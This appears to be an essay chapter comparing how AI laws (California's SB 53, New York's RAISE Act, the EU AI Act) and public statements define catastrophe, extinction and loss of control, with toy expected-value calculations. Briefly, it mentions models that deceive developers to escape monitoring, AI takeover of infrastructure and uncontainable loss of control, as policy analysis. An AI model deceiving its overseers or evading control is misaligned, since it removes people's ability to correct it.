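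Their scales still don't separate the outcomes that matter most here. The highest band for deaths is "billions or more", which covers both a war that kills five billion people and one that kills all eight billion. The longest duration is "centuries or more", which covers both a dictatorship that falls after three hundred years and one that never falls. A separate diagram distinguishes catastrophe, collapse and extinction, and shows whether humanity recovers from each. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction is permanent, but low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether civilisation would recover from a collapse.

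They also read the Act as covering slow harms, such as a gradual collapse after AI takes over critical infrastructure, although its definition refers to "events or incidents". For comparison, they quote a report for the UN's disaster risk office that includes "the irreversible end of development" in its definition of existential risk. That wording would cover permanent stagnation, and perhaps the billion years of peaceful equality that Cremer and Kemp imagine.

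California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The definition covers only harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

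Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold, even if nobody died. The extinction of eight billion people would exceed it about 160 million times over but fall into the same legal category. The exact number seems to have been negotiable. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 100, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version, on the New York State Senate website, has "more than fifty people".

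Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that it aligned some key definitions with California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal in November, and that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A similar law in Illinois, which also requires independent audits, takes effect in early 2027. The federal government may oppose these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) cites an executive order by President Trump that suggests several ways to challenge them.

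The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no casualty threshold. A model that helped a government abolish elections could therefore pose a systemic risk even if nobody died. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers who sign it must assess. It also includes difficulty of reversal among the features that can help make a risk systemic, which is the closest any of these texts comes to the idea of lock-in.

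| Law | What it counts | Extinction in the definitions? | Loss without deaths? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Serious harm or setback to civilisation | Yes | Arguably | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No | Injury or property damage only | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | No | Injury or property damage only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
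| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety, rights or society | No | Yes, but not lost potential as such | Duties for general-purpose models in force |

A threshold of 50 people may still help to prevent extinction. An AI system that could help to kill billions could almost certainly help to kill more than 50, so a developer who looks for the smaller danger should also find the larger one. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

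These provisions would do little about gradual disempowerment, which might involve no single incident, no crime and no model that evades control. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a legal surveillance programme that helped a president stay in power for life.

Lawmakers have a good reason not to write "humanity's potential" into a statute. Cremer and Kemp object that definitions based on lost value depend on one group's values, and this objection is more serious when the definition binds everybody. But a law can guard against lock-in without describing the ideal future. Constitutions already do this with regular elections and term limits, and a legislature could also require that officials always be able to replace an AI system that runs a public service.

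### What public statements mean by extinction and loss of control

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Taken literally, "extinction" excludes every disaster that people survive. The comparison may also have led some readers to think that a nuclear war would kill everybody, though the evidence suggests it would probably leave survivors. The signatories called both pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks" and did not claim that either would cause extinction.

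Critics complained that the statement named no mechanism. The Center wanted a short sentence that people with different fears could all sign, and a list of mechanisms would have lost some of them. A signatory might have feared an engineered virus, a war fought by machines or an AI takeover. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against an engineered virus but do little about an AI takeover. Knowing that the signatories agreed about the danger is useful, but it is not enough to choose a policy.

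An editorial in *Nature*, which Willis and colleagues quote, objected instead to the statement's priorities. It compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This objection would apply even if the signatories had described a mechanism in detail.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, uses a different concept, "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anybody's control and people have no easy way to regain it. The definition doesn't require any deaths, and it doesn't quite require the loss to be permanent, so some loss-of-control scenarios are much milder than extinction. Extinction could also happen without a loss of control, for example if an AI followed a terrorist's instructions.

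*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. The most severe degree can no longer be contained. A bounded loss of control could in principle kill billions of people without being an existential disaster, if the survivors regained control and rebuilt. A policymaker who asks experts for the chance of "losing control" should therefore also ask which degree they mean.

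### Which measures address which disaster

Willis and colleagues list ways to reduce each risk they assess, and the lists differ most in what governments could do after a disaster. For nuclear war, they suggest stocks of food and medicine and plans to keep a government running. For supervolcanoes, they know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, so reducing the risk depends mostly on warning, evacuation and recovery. For AI, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable", because nobody knows what the disaster would look like. All their suggestions for AI concern prevention and control, such as human oversight and the ability to modify or withdraw a system.

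"Not applicable" seems too strong for an AI-designed plague, because vaccines and food stocks would help as they would in any other plague. It is more reasonable for an AI takeover, though a government might still prepare by keeping some power stations and communications networks that could run without AI.

The measures differ in which catastrophe they address. This table gives a rough judgment of each one's main effect.

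| Measure | Mass death | Extinction | Ruined future with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | Large | Small | Small |
| Refuges for a few thousand people | Almost none | Possibly large | Helps only if the refuges aid rebuilding |
| Stored seeds, tools and manuals | Some | Some | Helps against collapse, not dictatorship |
| Limits on who can command automated armies and police | Some | Small | Helps against dictatorship, not collapse |

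Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms would class the first three measures mainly as resilience. The last is a form of prevention, but against a disaster that their model of extinction doesn't cover. A government that funded only the first three could be well prepared for a nuclear winter but have no protection against a permanent coup.

Some measures reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would cut the chance of an extinction-level plague this century from 3 to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1 to 4 per cent. It would save 160 million lives in expectation, so anyone who counts only deaths would have a strong reason to build it. If a free future is worth 100, the dictatorship 5 and extinction 0, the change in the expected value of the future is

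0.02 × 100 − 0.03 × 95 = −0.85

Someone concerned with humanity's potential should therefore oppose the system. If it raised the chance of dictatorship by only two percentage points, the result would be slightly positive and both people would support it. They would then disagree only about how much freedom to give up for a given gain in safety, which governments have to decide anyway.

### Surviving and having a good future

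Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a series of essays called *Better Futures* in 2025, mostly by William MacAskill. It argues that people who care about the long-term future have concentrated too much on survival and too little on how good the future will be. The central idea is a product:

expected value = chance of survival × average value if humanity survives

Value here runs from 0, which is about as good as extinction, to 1 for the best future humanity could realistically achieve. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the average value of the future given survival is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 0.9 gives 0.09, a gain of 0.01. Raising the average value to 0.2 instead gives 0.16, a gain of 0.08, which is eight times as large.

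The difference comes from how much room each factor has to improve. Perfect safety would raise the total only from 0.08 to 0.1, while achieving the best future whenever humanity survived would raise it to 0.8. These inputs are invented, but whenever the second factor is the lower of the two, raising it by a point adds more to the total than raising the first by a point.

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse give a reason to expect so low a value. They think a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, because a civilisation could get almost everything right and still lose most of the possible value through one mistake. It might be free, rich and peaceful, for example, but treat trillions of conscious digital minds as property. Most respectable citizens of many past societies did not find slavery monstrous, so the comfort of the people in charge is weak evidence that nothing is badly wrong.

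Priorities also depend on cost, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a billion dollars could raise either the chance of survival by one percentage point or the average value by a tenth of a point. The first change adds 0.001 and the second adds 0.0008, so the money is better spent on survival. With these inputs, that holds whenever a point of survival costs less than an eighth as much as a point of value.

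It may well be that much cheaper. Engineers know how to build vaccine factories, but nobody has a tested method for making the next million years ten points better. A campaign that improves people's values today may also have no effect in five hundred years. MacAskill replies that AI may soon make some choices last, because institutions run by AI could enforce their founders' wishes indefinitely. He suggests preventing any small group from seizing power, agreeing on rules for the resources of space before anybody can claim them, and deciding what rights digital minds should have. The first is fairly concrete and would appeal to people who have never thought about the far future. The other two depend on forecasts that could easily be wrong.

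The comparison also depends on how we define "survival". Suppose that half of the surviving futures are permanent dictatorships worth nothing. If we count them as failures, the chance of success is 0.4 and the average value of a success is 0.2. The total is still 0.08, but a ten-point rise in the second factor is now only twice as good as the same rise in the first, instead of eight times as good. Work against permanent dictatorship also now counts toward the first factor instead of the second. Nothing about the world has changed, so the ratio of eight is not enough on its own to decide where to spend money.

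A deeper objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as the best future. A person who thinks that a free and comfortable life on Earth is most of what matters might set the average value at 0.9. A ten-point rise in the chance of survival would then add 0.09, while the same rise in value would add 0.08, so survival would come first. People who want to improve the future also risk promoting their own ideals, and making those ideals permanent would itself be a lock-in. MacAskill's answer is to aim for a world that keeps many options open and lets people with different values bargain with each other. This avoids choosing a final outcome, but even a fair bargain depends on who takes part, and factory-farmed animals and unborn people do not.

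### What present lives alone would justify

The three main views agree more about what to do than their theories suggest. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the best-known case for this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

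American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. In a simplified version of the calculation, if a programme lowered the chance that a catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, saving them is worth $3.4 trillion, without counting foreigners or people not yet born.

The result depends on how high the risk is. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Removing a tenth of that risk would save about 130,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $1.3 trillion before discounting deaths late in the century. So even sceptical forecasts support a large budget, if spending can reduce the risk that much. If the whole risk were one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only $3.4 billion, though someone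 who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would still pay far more.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not follow that second person. They object that the argument from future lives would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today to reduce existential risk, which voters in a democracy would not accept. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, called this a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the same reduction in risk, because the most effective measures would be justified on that basis anyway.

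The agreement does not extend to refuges. A refuge for 5,000 people with a one in a hundred chance of being needed saves 50 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $500 million, so a $2 billion refuge would fail a cost-benefit test. But someone who thinks those 5,000 people might preserve the whole human future would consider it an excellent investment. Shulman and Thornley allow for some spending of this kind because many citizens would pay a modest amount for humanity's long-term survival, just as they pay to protect species they will never see.

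The gap is wider for lock-in. Cost-benefit analysis can count what living people would pay to avoid a permanent dictatorship, but it gives almost no weight to the people who would live under it centuries later. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a loss 500 years from now counts for about one 20,000th of the same loss today. At that rate, a dictatorship that lasted forever would count as hardly worse than one that fell after five centuries.
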